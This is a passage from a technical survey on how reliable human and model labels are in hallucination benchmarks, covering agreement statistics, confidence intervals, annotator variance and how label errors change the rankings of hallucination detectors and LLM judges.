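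When Calderon and colleagues tested six models on *SummEval*, however, most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency with the article. Consistency is the quality that matters for hallucination. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old, so current models may not fail in the same way.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and compares alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, grows by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination.

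The test works well when the human labels are good. In one set of images with known correct answers, an average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Hallucination labels may not meet that condition. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that assigns labels at random can pass when agreement falls below 0.1. The first-pass alpha in MDHJudgments was 0.15. With the default margin, a model could reduce alpha to about 0.065 and stay within the permitted loss.

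The test could also reject a good model. In MDHJudgments, a model that found most of the errors would disagree with first-pass annotators who had missed four out of five, lowering the panel's agreement. A model that missed the same errors as the annotators would do better. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors shared by the model and the people.

Both standard tests need at least three human labels per item, which a dataset with one annotator does not have. Calderon and colleagues offer a version for a single expert, which compares how closely the model and non-experts match the expert's labels. This version treats the expert's labels as the standard, so it cannot show whether a second expert would have chosen the same ones.

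## How much two or three experts and a small sample can support

A published error rate or agreement figure would have been somewhat different with other items or other annotators. The usual margins of error account only for the choice of items.

### The margin from the items

Suppose an expert checks a random sample of 100 labels and accepts 95. Another random sample might have contained two bad labels or nine. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, using a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. Wilson's formula works well for shares near 0% or 100%. With p as the accepted share, n as the sample size and z = 1.96:

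interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 out of 100, the interval runs from 89% to 98%. By this expert's standard, the error rate in the whole dataset could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Labels checked | Labels rejected | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
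| 500 | 25 | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4.1% to 6.0% |

A small sample leaves the error rate uncertain even when reviewers find no errors. Both MedHal reviewers accepted all 100 labels on summaries, but the confidence interval for the error rate still extends to 3.7%.

Some papers instead quote a worst-case margin, which assumes that half of the labels are wrong, the error rate at which samples vary most. For 100 items, this margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 9.8 percentage points. It is useful for planning because researchers can calculate it before they check any labels, but it is too wide for an error rate of 5%.

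These margins assume a random sample. Klie and colleagues report that one team estimated the error rate of TACRED, the relation dataset, at around 50% from a small, biased sample, about twice the 23.9% found in the full check.

### Intervals for kappa

Kappa has no equally simple formula that works in small samples, so researchers often use the bootstrap. For an overlap subset of 100 answers, it works like this:

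1. Draw 100 answers at random from the subset, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each answer keeps all its labels.
2. Calculate kappa for the new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against large-sample formulas for Fleiss' kappa and recommends the bootstrap, using a script from Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. If several items come from one dialogue or one long answer, researchers should resample whole dialogues or answers, because items from the same one are not independent.

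When hallucinations are rare, the interval for kappa can be too wide to be useful. The two earlier sets of 100 answers both have 90% agreement, but in the balanced set kappa is 0.80, with an interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.90. In the sparse set, where only two answers were marked by both annotators, kappa is 0.23 and the interval runs from just below 0 to about 0.55. About 13% of the random draws contain neither of those two answers, and in those draws kappa falls below zero.

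The number of marked answers therefore matters as much as the size of the overlap. Klie and colleagues recommend about 500 items to estimate a kappa of 0.8 to within 0.05. That is about right when the labels are evenly split, but 500 answers with the sparse set's proportions would still give an interval from about 0.09 to 0.38.

### What dataset papers report

Of the 591 papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed, 314 described human annotation or validation. Most of the agreement figures covered the complete dataset, but when researchers checked only a subset, it was often too small for a precise figure:

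| | Error rates | Agreement figures |
|---|---|---|
| Figures found | 80 | 288 |
| Based on a subset of the data | 64 | 91 |
| Median size of the subset | 200 items | 200 items |

None of the papers gave a statistical reason for the size of its error-rate sample. Most used a round number, such as 100 or 200, or a fixed percentage of the data. With the median sample of 200 and the median error rate of 6%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. Of the 91 subsets used to measure agreement, 26 had 100 items or fewer, and the survey found no confidence intervals for agreement.

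The survey also found that 52% of papers gave no interpretation of their agreement figure, and 27% described it with a word of their own choosing, in some cases calling a value below 0.3 "reasonable". Only 5% compared the figure with earlier studies. The survey covers well-known datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues expect practice elsewhere to be worse.

### Annotators are a sample too

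The two MedHal reviewers judged the same 400 labels. The interval for the error rate is 10.7% to 17.5% with the strict reviewer's verdicts and 2.3% to 6.1% with the lenient reviewer's. These intervals don't overlap. Each estimates the error rate that one reviewer would find in the rest of the dataset.

Sample size was probably not the main problem in TACRED, although Klie and colleagues use the dataset to argue for larger samples. The interval around the builders' estimate of 6.7% runs only from 4.4% to 10.1%. If the builders' sample was random, checking a larger one in the same way would have narrowed the interval but left it far from 23.9%.

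Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual variance formulas for agreement figures account only for the sampling of items, so their results don't extend beyond the raters who took part. In his example, nine psychologists sorted 40 images into five stages of physical development, and kappa was 0.62. Leaving out one psychologist raised kappa to 0.69, while leaving out another lowered it to 0.60. Among the 36 possible groups of seven, agreement ranged from about 0.59 to 0.72.

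Gwet's solution adds the variation between annotators to the margin of error. It requires every annotator to label every item, and it is of little use with two annotators, because they form only one pair and so give only one kappa. Three annotators form three pairs, which at least shows whether one annotator disagrees with the other two.

Statisticians call annotators "fixed" if the results are meant to describe only those people, and "random" if the people stand for a larger group. According to ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, researchers often misunderstand the distinction. A kappa from two experts, with a bootstrap interval, treats the experts as fixed. It is a good estimate of how well those two would agree on more items of the same kind. Predicting whether two other experts would agree requires a wider margin of error, which can't be calculated from the first two experts' labels.

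Reliability can also look better when the calculation treats the task as fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) gives this as one reason that agreement between essay raters is usually high. The coefficients were notably lower when the calculation also generalized to other writing tasks. Two experts who agree about infectious disease questions may likewise agree less about nutrition questions.

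### What a third, fifth and tenth annotator add

A simple model separates the sources of variation. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) describes a standard version for numerical ratings, in which each rating is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the annotator and a remainder. It fits yes/no labels only roughly, but well enough to show the pattern. If K annotators all label the same N answers, the variance of the estimated hallucination rate is:

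variance = item variance / N + annotator variance / K + remaining variance / (N × K)

Suppose the three variances are 0.09, 0.0016 and 0.07. The middle one means that annotators' marking rates typically differ from the average by 4 percentage points, so if the average annotator marks 20% of answers, others might mark 16% or 24%. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and what the whole population of annotators would find on average. In percentage points:

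| Annotators | 100 answers | 500 answers | 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

If a single annotator labels 2,000 answers instead of 100, the error falls only from 5.7 to 4.1 points, and no number of answers can bring it below 4. Three annotators who each label the same 100 answers also reach 4.1, with 300 labels instead of 2,000. With ten annotators, the number of answers is the main limit, and going from 100 to 500 nearly halves the error.

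Extra annotators also make the labels on individual answers more dependable. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) uses the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If one annotator's labels have a reliability of 0.60, averaging the labels of two raises it to 0.75, three to 0.82, five to 0.88 and ten to 0.94. The second annotator adds 0.15 and the third 0.07, while the sixth to tenth together add only 0.06.

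Both formulas treat the annotators as a random sample from a population whose average judgement is the target. Neither formula detects a blind spot that the whole population shares.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a project can pay for 1,000 labels and the variances are the same as before:

| Design | Different answers | Standard error of the rate | Answers with more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|
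| One annotator labels everything | 1,000 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Two annotators label every answer | 500 | 3.2 | 500 |
| Five annotators label every answer | 200 | 2.9 | 200 |
| Ten annotators label every answer | 100 | 3.4 | 100 |
| Five annotators divide the answers between them | 1,000 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Five divide the answers, but 250 get a second label | 750 | 2.3 | 250 |

Dividing the answers gives the most precise rate, because it uses many answers and averages out the differences between five people. It produces no agreement figure, but the last design adds one with almost no loss of precision. That makes the last design the best choice here if the main goal is to measure how often a model hallucinates.

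The result depends on how much annotators differ. If their marking rates typically differed from the average by only 1 point, one annotator labelling 1,000 answers would give an error of 1.6 points, and five annotators all labelling the same 200 would give 2.3. A pilot with several annotators can show how much they differ. The table also leaves out the cost of recruiting and training annotators, which is a reason to prefer smaller teams.

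Experiments on real ratings have led to different conclusions, partly because their goals differed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested whether repeated studies would rank systems in the same order. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per item on half as many documents, so the paper recommends spending the budget on more items.

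*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets of human ratings for safety, toxicity or offensiveness. The study simulated two models, randomly altered 30% of one model's responses, and counted how many ratings a statistical test needed to tell the two apart. In two of the datasets, some measures that compared the full spread of opinion on each item needed 1,000 ratings, with 40 to 100 people rating each item, while measures based on the most common label needed at least 2,500 ratings. In the third dataset, accuracy needed only one rating per item.

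These tasks are more subjective than most hallucination labelling. Once two or three people have labelled an overlap subset, a benchmark with one reference label per answer will usually gain more from extra answers than from extra labels per answer. Publishing the share of people who consider an answer hallucinated requires many more labels per answer.

Pandita and colleagues also found that the number of ratings needed depends on whether the calculation accounts for who rated what. In the toxicity dataset, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the researchers ignored this in their simulation, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When they kept the batches together, it took 2,500. One strict annotator affects every item in a batch, so 20 labels from one person contain less information than 20 from different people.

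For training data, the choice between collecting repeated labels on old examples and labelling new ones depends on how many labels are wrong. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added errors to the labels of a set of handwritten digits. The more errors they added, the more a classifier gained from repeated labels compared with new examples.

### PsiloQA

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) introduces PsiloQA, a dataset of about 70,000 answers in 14 languages with hallucinated spans marked. GPT-4o wrote the questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages, other models answered without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o then marked the errors in their answers.

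To check GPT-4o's marks, three annotators with master's degrees labelled 100 random answers from the English test set. The average overlap between pairs of annotators, measured as intersection over union, was 76.8%. The overlap between GPT-4o's spans and the annotators' pooled spans, which included everything at least one of them had marked, was 71.0%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because only the second uses pooled spans.

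Rykov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is "a reliable annotator" when it has the correct context. They cite the worst-case margin of 9.8 points. This margin also holds for an average of scores between 0% and 100%, so GPT-4o's overlap with these three people on similar English answers is probably between 61% and 81%. The margin doesn't apply to three different annotators or to the other 13 languages, which make up about two-thirds of the dataset. Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's skill varies between languages and may affect label quality.

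There is indirect evidence for those languages. A detector trained on all of PsiloQA was also tested on Mu-SHROOM, which has human labels in the same 14 languages, and its overlap with those labels ranged from 38% in Chinese to 73% in Italian. This suggests that GPT-4o's labels contain useful information in every language. But a detector can learn from labels that are often wrong, so the overlap does not give an error rate for GPT-4o's labels in any language.

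A direct check would have been affordable. Rykov and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels cost $535, and that having two people annotate each of the roughly 5,900 question-answering items in RAGTruth cost about $3,000. At the RAGTruth rate, two people could have checked 100 answers in each of the other 13 languages for about $650, although finding suitable annotators for some languages might have cost more.

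### AuthenHallu

For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) selected 400 real conversations with chatbots, each containing two question-reply pairs (800 pairs in total). Three annotators separately labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. One of the three then labelled the other 200 alone.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.591, but it covers only the first 400 pairs and measures agreement only on whether a reply contained a hallucination, not on which of three types it was. If the annotators marked about 31% of these replies as containing hallucinations, the rate in the finished dataset, then all three agreed on about 74% of the 400 pairs and the lead annotator decided the remaining labels, roughly 105. The interval for kappa is about 0.52 to 0.66, or somewhat wider if replies in the same conversation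 are not independent.

The other 400 pairs have one label each, so agreement cannot be measured for half of the benchmark. The kappa from the first half is still relevant, because the texts came from the same selection process and the annotator had taken part in the first round. If that kappa, 0.591, is taken as the reliability of one annotator's labels, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.81 for the average of three. This is only a rough comparison, because the lead annotator's decisions are not an average, but labels in the second half are probably less dependable than those in the first.

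Ren and colleagues first call the agreement "moderate" and take it as a sign that the training worked and the task was well defined, but they call it "high" when discussing limitations. "Moderate" fits the figure better. They could strengthen the labels for the second half of the conversations by having another annotator label 100 of them, and by comparing how often the lone annotator and the other two marked hallucinations in the first half.

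### Experts who share more than the guidelines

AuthenHallu's annotators came from the research team and its professional network. Such people are easy to train and may understand the task better than anyone else, but they may also agree because of things they have discussed and never written down. Klie and colleagues warn that experts or project managers who run a pilot may rely on implicit knowledge that other annotators lack. James adds that similar experts can agree closely while reinforcing one another's biases.

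For example, one AuthenHallu user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described what the drug is. The published label is "hallucination" because the reply conflicts with the request. An outsider might consider the reply evasive but not false. If the three annotators had discussed such cases during training, their agreement would partly result from that discussion.

The simplest test is to give the written guidelines to someone who has never spoken to the team and have that person label the overlap subset. If agreement falls sharply, the guidelines are probably incomplete, or the newcomer lacks the necessary knowledge. The reasons behind the disputed labels should show which.

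Outside annotators don't always need to be experts. James cites studies in which the combined labels of non-experts were highly reliable for general tasks such as judging sentiment, and others in which labelling legal texts required specialists. Training narrows the gap between non-experts and experts, but experts need it too, because they may know the subject but not the labelling rules. In the survey by Klie and colleagues, only one paper mentioned training its experts.

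The evidence on hallucinations is also mixed. Crowdworkers rejected many correct labels in M4FC, but in MDHJudgments the medical experts missed more errors than the students did, possibly because the experts looked fewer things up. A reasonable team for a specialised dataset would include at least one expert and at least one trained non-expert who has to check sources.

### What a paper should report

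Klie and colleagues ask for the number and background of annotators, the size of every subset, the agreement measures and the method of settling disputes. James adds confidence intervals, missing labels and the prevalence of each label. For a hallucination dataset checked by a few people, readers need these details:

- **Coverage:** which items each figure covers, how the researchers chose them, and which labels in the finished dataset come from one person or from a model alone.
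- **Annotators:** how they were recruited and trained, whether they helped write the paper or the guidelines, and how often each one marked a hallucination.
- **Counts:** how many items both annotators marked, only one marked and neither marked, for every pair of annotators.
- **Margins:** a confidence interval for each error rate and coefficient, with a statement that it covers the choice of items and not the choice of annotators.
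- **Raw labels:** every label from before any discussion, with a permanent code for each annotator, so that others can track one person's labels across items.

A conclusion about label reliability should cover only the replies on which agreement was measured. AuthenHallu's data supports the claim that three annotators agreed moderately on 400 English replies. The claim that the benchmark has reliable labels is broader, because it also covers another 400 replies that only one person labelled.

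## What label errors do to the scores of hallucination detectors

A detector's score measures how well its predictions match the reference labels. When a label is wrong, a detector loses credit for judging the answer correctly and gains credit for making the same mistake as the annotator. Wrong labels can be common even in well-known datasets. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 6.1% of labels are wrong in the test set of CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, and up to 30% in GoEmotions, a dataset for classifying emotions. The effect on a comparison between detectors depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones.

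### Random errors shrink the differences

Suppose a share e of yes/no labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the detector's own mistakes. A detector with true accuracy a matches the reference when both are right or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 10% of labels wrong, a detector that is right 90% of the time scores 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. One that is right 85% of the time scores 0.765 + 0.015, or 78%. The better detector still leads, but by four points instead of five:

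| Wrong labels | Perfect detector | 90% detector | 85% detector | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 81.5% | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| 20% | 80% | 74% | 71% | 3 points |

Random errors in a fraction e of the labels multiply every accuracy gap between detectors by (1 − 2e). A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, so with 10% random errors a comparison needs about 56% more labelled answers to be equally conclusive.

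Random label errors distort precision and recall more when hallucinations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, five hallucinations are labelled as correct and 95 correct answers are labelled as hallucinations. A perfect detector flags the 50 real hallucinations, and 45 of them are among the 140 answers labelled as hallucinations. Its measured precision is 90%, but its measured recall is only 32%.

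### Patterned errors can reverse a ranking

Annotators tend to miss subtle hallucinations more often than obvious ones, so their errors are seldom random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and the reference records 70 of them. One detector finds all 100, and another finds only the recorded 70. Neither raises a false alarm about a correct answer:

| | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
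|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all 100 | 70% | 100% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Finds only the recorded 70 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Scoring the detectors against the reference labels puts them in the wrong order, although only 3% of the labels are wrong. In MDHJudgments, GPT-5 was in a similar position to the first detector, and its precision rose from 2% to 90% after adjudication.

A detector can learn to repeat annotators' errors if it is trained on their labels, or on data with the same mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model that may have learned errors this way. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models were marked wrong more often than weaker ones, which suggests a bad label. One suspect reference answer claimed that Japanese business etiquette expects women to take the lead in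 meetings.

Most models seldom agreed with labels that the method had identified as wrong. The exception was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, which scores answers to help train other models. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with the benchmarks or tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel can't tell from the models' responses which explanation is correct. In either case, the wrong labels raise its score relative to those of other models.

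Their study also shows that label errors spread when builders make new benchmarks from old ones, as they often do. The errors reappear in the new dataset, sometimes in many variants of one question. Two benchmarks that produce the same ranking may therefore share the same wrong labels.

Patterned errors are also more harmful in training data. Chen and colleagues released TRIVIA+ with deliberately noisy training labels and found that errors that depended on the answer's content significantly reduced detectors' performance, while random errors did not.

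### Seven judges scored against one annotator

Valjakka and colleagues scored seven LLM judges on their 900 answers against only the primary annotator's factual-correctness labels. They ran each judge with a faithfulness prompt and a factual-correctness prompt. The faithfulness prompt covers anything the reference answer does not support, while the factual-correctness prompt covers only contradictions and false details.

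On the 300 answers written by Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4 had 110 false positives (answers it flagged and the annotator passed) and one false negative with the faithfulness prompt. With the factual-correctness prompt, it had 20 false positives and 13 false negatives. These are the totals for all 900 answers, with false positives first:

| Judge | Errors, faithfulness prompt | Labels matched | Errors, factual-correctness prompt | Labels matched |
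|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 + 43 | 86% | 54 + 58 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 381 + 4 | 57% | 76 + 47 | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 + 15 | 70% | 58 + 66 | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 + 50 | 75% | 65 + 90 | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 + 61 | 73% | 51 + 136 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 + 48 | 64% | 95 + 122 | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 + 108 | 64% | 26 + 260 | 68% |

GPT-5.4 came last with one prompt and second with the other. Every judge had fewer false positives with the factual-correctness prompt, but with that prompt Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations the annotator had marked.

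The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. The researchers therefore gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each prompt. The faithfulness prompt produced 266 false positives in its short version and 317 in its structured version, while the factual-correctness prompt produced 60 and 56. The structured version did worse for faithfulness, so the definition of a hallucination must explain most of the improvement.

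### Which of these results one annotator can support

The primary and second annotators disagreed on 29 of the 300 answers they both labelled. Cohen's kappa was 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.729 to 0.879. This level of agreement is enough to support some of the study's conclusions but not others.

Annotator error is unlikely to explain the effect of the prompt on GPT-5.4. The judge flagged 778 answers with the faithfulness prompt and 430 with the other, and these counts do not depend on anyone's labels. The labels matter only for deciding which prompt was more accurate. Measured against them, the judge made 385 errors with the faithfulness prompt and 123 with the other. Changing one label can narrow that difference by at most two, so at least 131 labels would have to be wrong, all in the same direction, to make the two prompts equally accurate.

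If the primary annotator was wrong in all 29 disputes and at the same rate in the other 600 answers, about 87 labels would be wrong. Even if every wrong label had favoured the factual-correctness prompt, correcting them would leave that prompt with 210 errors, still fewer than the faithfulness prompt's 298.

This calculation leaves out any mistakes that both annotators made. But when the researchers removed extra details from answers that both annotators had passed, many of the flags GPT-5-mini had raised with the faithfulness prompt disappeared. For example, the reference answer to a question about the River Yarra was "Melbourne". GPT-5-mini flagged an answer that correctly added that Melbourne is the capital of the state of Victoria, but passed the shortened version.

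The ranking of the best judges is much less certain. With the factual-correctness prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 made 112 errors, GPT-5.4 made 123 and GPT-5-mini made 124. Changing six labels could put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude, and a second annotator would probably have changed dozens.

Those changes might well favour GPT-5.4. The published kappa implies that the same annotator marked a hallucination in nearly all of the 29 disputes. Both annotators passed 140 answers, so the stricter one must have marked 52% or 53% of the 300, and the more lenient one 44% or 45%. The primary annotator marked 45% of all 900 answers, so was probably the more lenient one. Stricter labels help judges that flag more answers, and GPT-5.4 flagged 430 while Claude flagged 397.

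Llama-3-8B's last place looks safer. It flagged only 167 answers with the factual-correctness prompt, so stricter labels would probably lower its score further.

The judges also made many of their errors on answers that people found harder to label. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa with the primary annotator fell from 0.79 on complete answers to 0.56 on cut-off ones. The second annotator's kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.75. Nearly three-quarters of the cut-off answers were to questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The annotators disagreed on 14 of the 99 TruthfulQA answers they both labelled, compared with six of 102 for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

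### Why agreement on the wrong criterion does not help

Adding annotators or training them better does not help if they all apply the wrong criterion, because they will only apply it more consistently. Valjakka and colleagues therefore recommend checking labels against the criterion the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The damage to detector scores can be severe. Suppose a benchmark of factual correctness used GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels for these 900 answers as its reference, and the primary annotator's labels were the truth. A perfect detector would flag 401 answers, while a useless one might flag all 900:

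| | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 99% | 51% | 0.67 |
| Detector that flags every answer | 86% | 100% | 0.93 |

The useless detector wins easily because the reference marks 778 answers as hallucinated.

Other automatic labels err in the opposite direction. Valjakka and colleagues also labelled the answers using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference. With thresholds chosen on separate answers, this method missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations and wrongly labelled 63 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations. A model that tested whether the reference implied the answer missed only six hallucinations, but it wrongly labelled 468 of the 499 correct answers. Detector studies have used both methods to produce reference labels, so a detector's rank may depend on which one the researchers chose.

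The false positives in this study are errors only if the answers are judged on factual correctness. GPT-5.4 was following its instructions when it flagged unsupported details. Claude Opus 4.7 scored far better with the same prompt, apparently because it interpreted the instructions more loosely. If people had labelled the answers for faithfulness, GPT-5.4 might have scored higher than Claude. No such labels exist, so the study can't show which judge is better at detecting unfaithful answers.

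### Corrected labels in other benchmarks

Researchers have corrected the labels of several benchmarks and scored the same models again. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) did this for POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in an image. A typical question is "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" POPE took its answers from an existing image dataset. For *RePOPE*, two people relabelled all 500 images by consensus.

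They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, often because the image showed a similar object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. Neuhaus and Hein corrected these labels and removed ambiguous questions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Here are three of the 17 models they tested:

| Model | "Yes" answers in the original test | F1 with original labels | F1 with corrected labels |
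|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |

The original labels favoured models that answered "yes" too readily, a tendency that a benchmark for hallucinated objects should penalise. When a label wrongly recorded a scooter as a motorcycle, a model that made the same mistake gained a point, and a model that distinguished the two lost one. Only 1.4 points separated first from twelfth place in the original scores, so fairly small changes in F1 could also produce large changes in rank.

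Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets for *Verifying the Verifiers*. They judged 117 labels (6.7%) to be wrong and another 159 statements (9.1%) to be ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine models. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the other eight models' scores all rose more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed in first place.

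The way the researchers found the errors may have contributed to MiniCheck's fall. Four language models labelled every statement, and people reviewed only 344 items on which at least one of the four disagreed with the dataset and gave convincing reasons. Any wrong label that all four models accepted stayed in the test. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but some of the ranked models came from the same companies and may make judgments similar to theirs. The two reviewers of each item initially agreed only 52.4% of the time, so another team might have corrected or removed different items.

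Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found even more errors in some of the datasets that make up *TRUE*. They had several language models together label 160 items from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers then relabelled every item on which the models disagreed with the dataset, without seeing either label. The estimated error rates were 6.2% for paraphrases, 8.1% for fact-checking, 16.9% for the summaries from Maynez and colleagues, and 21.2% for dialogues.

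Language models scored up to 15% higher with the corrected labels. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, models' explanations may have influenced the adjudicators, which Nahum and colleagues avoided by hiding the labels. But they kept every label that the models had agreed with, so their corrections could only raise the models' combined score.

Benchmarks that keep only difficult items can concentrate label errors, because a model also appears to fail when it is right and the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 images that people had relabelled. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, but for 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group had supposedly got wrong.

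The same could happen with hallucinations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a strong detector disagrees with 45 of these and with 95 of the 950 correct labels. If a "hard" benchmark were made from these 140 answers, nearly a third of its labels would be wrong, so it would need more checking than the original dataset.

The share of wrong labels in a benchmark is not enough to judge how far its ranking of models can be trusted. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark that kept images on which one model had failed, Guo found that 32% of the images from the main source had no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet scoring that part of the benchmark with corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. The ranking changed much more in POPE, where fewer labels were wrong but the errors favoured models that often answered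 "yes".

### Tests for a ranking

When two people have labelled an overlap subset, the simplest test is to score every detector under each person's labels. Suppose two annotators label 300 answers and differ on 26, all of which only the second marks as hallucinated. Detector X flags five of the 26 and detector Y flags 15:

| Labels used | X is right | Y is right |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, 300 answers | 264 (88.0%) | 258 (86.0%) |
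| Second annotator, 300 answers | 248 (82.7%) | 262 (87.3%) |
| Only answers on which they agree, 274 answers | 243 (88.7%) | 247 (90.1%) |

A paper that used only the first annotator's labels would rank X above Y. A paper that used both sets could fairly conclude that the order depends on how strict the annotator is. Valjakka and colleagues could run this test on their 300 doubly labelled answers, although using fewer answers would make each score less precise.

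The last row of the table is useful but should not replace the other two, because dropping disputed answers makes a test easier.

*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) used a similar test to compare two verifiers, models that score proposed answers to questions about videos. An LLM had produced the original labels, and two people who were not authors audited some of them. One verifier led by 5.65 points when the researchers used audited labels where available, and by 5.48 points on the videos whose reference answers both people had confirmed. The choice of labels therefore barely affected the lead. The number of videos was a larger source of uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the second figure ran from 1.75 to 9.16 points.

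If only one person labelled the data, researchers can still count how many labels would have to change to reverse a result. Changing a label alters the gap between two detectors only if their predictions for that answer differ. The gap then moves by two answers, because one detector gains a correct prediction and the other loses one. A lead of 40 answers therefore survives any 19 wrong labels, while a lead of 11 survives any five.

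*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) applied this kind of worst-case test to a survey of benchmark papers from 2024 and 2026, checking which trends would remain if up to 5% of the yes/no labels in each year were wrong. Four of the larger increases remained, but some smaller changes could have been either increases or decreases. The test assumes that every error points the same way, so a result that fails it may still be correct.

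Removing doubtful items can change a ranking simply because fewer items remain. *BenchMarker* (2026) removed badly written questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and, to control for this, compared the new rankings with those from random sets of the same size. Ranks shifted by up to two places, more than they did with the random sets. Studies of label errors in hallucination data could include the same comparison.

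If the budget allows only a little relabelling, the answers on which the leading detectors disagree should come first. A second annotator should label them without seeing the original label or the detectors' predictions. This sample is useful for comparing detectors, but it overstates the dataset's rate of label errors because disputed answers are harder than average. Estimating that rate requires a separate random sample, which should include answers that every detector passed, because the disagreements leave out any hallucination that all the detectors missed.
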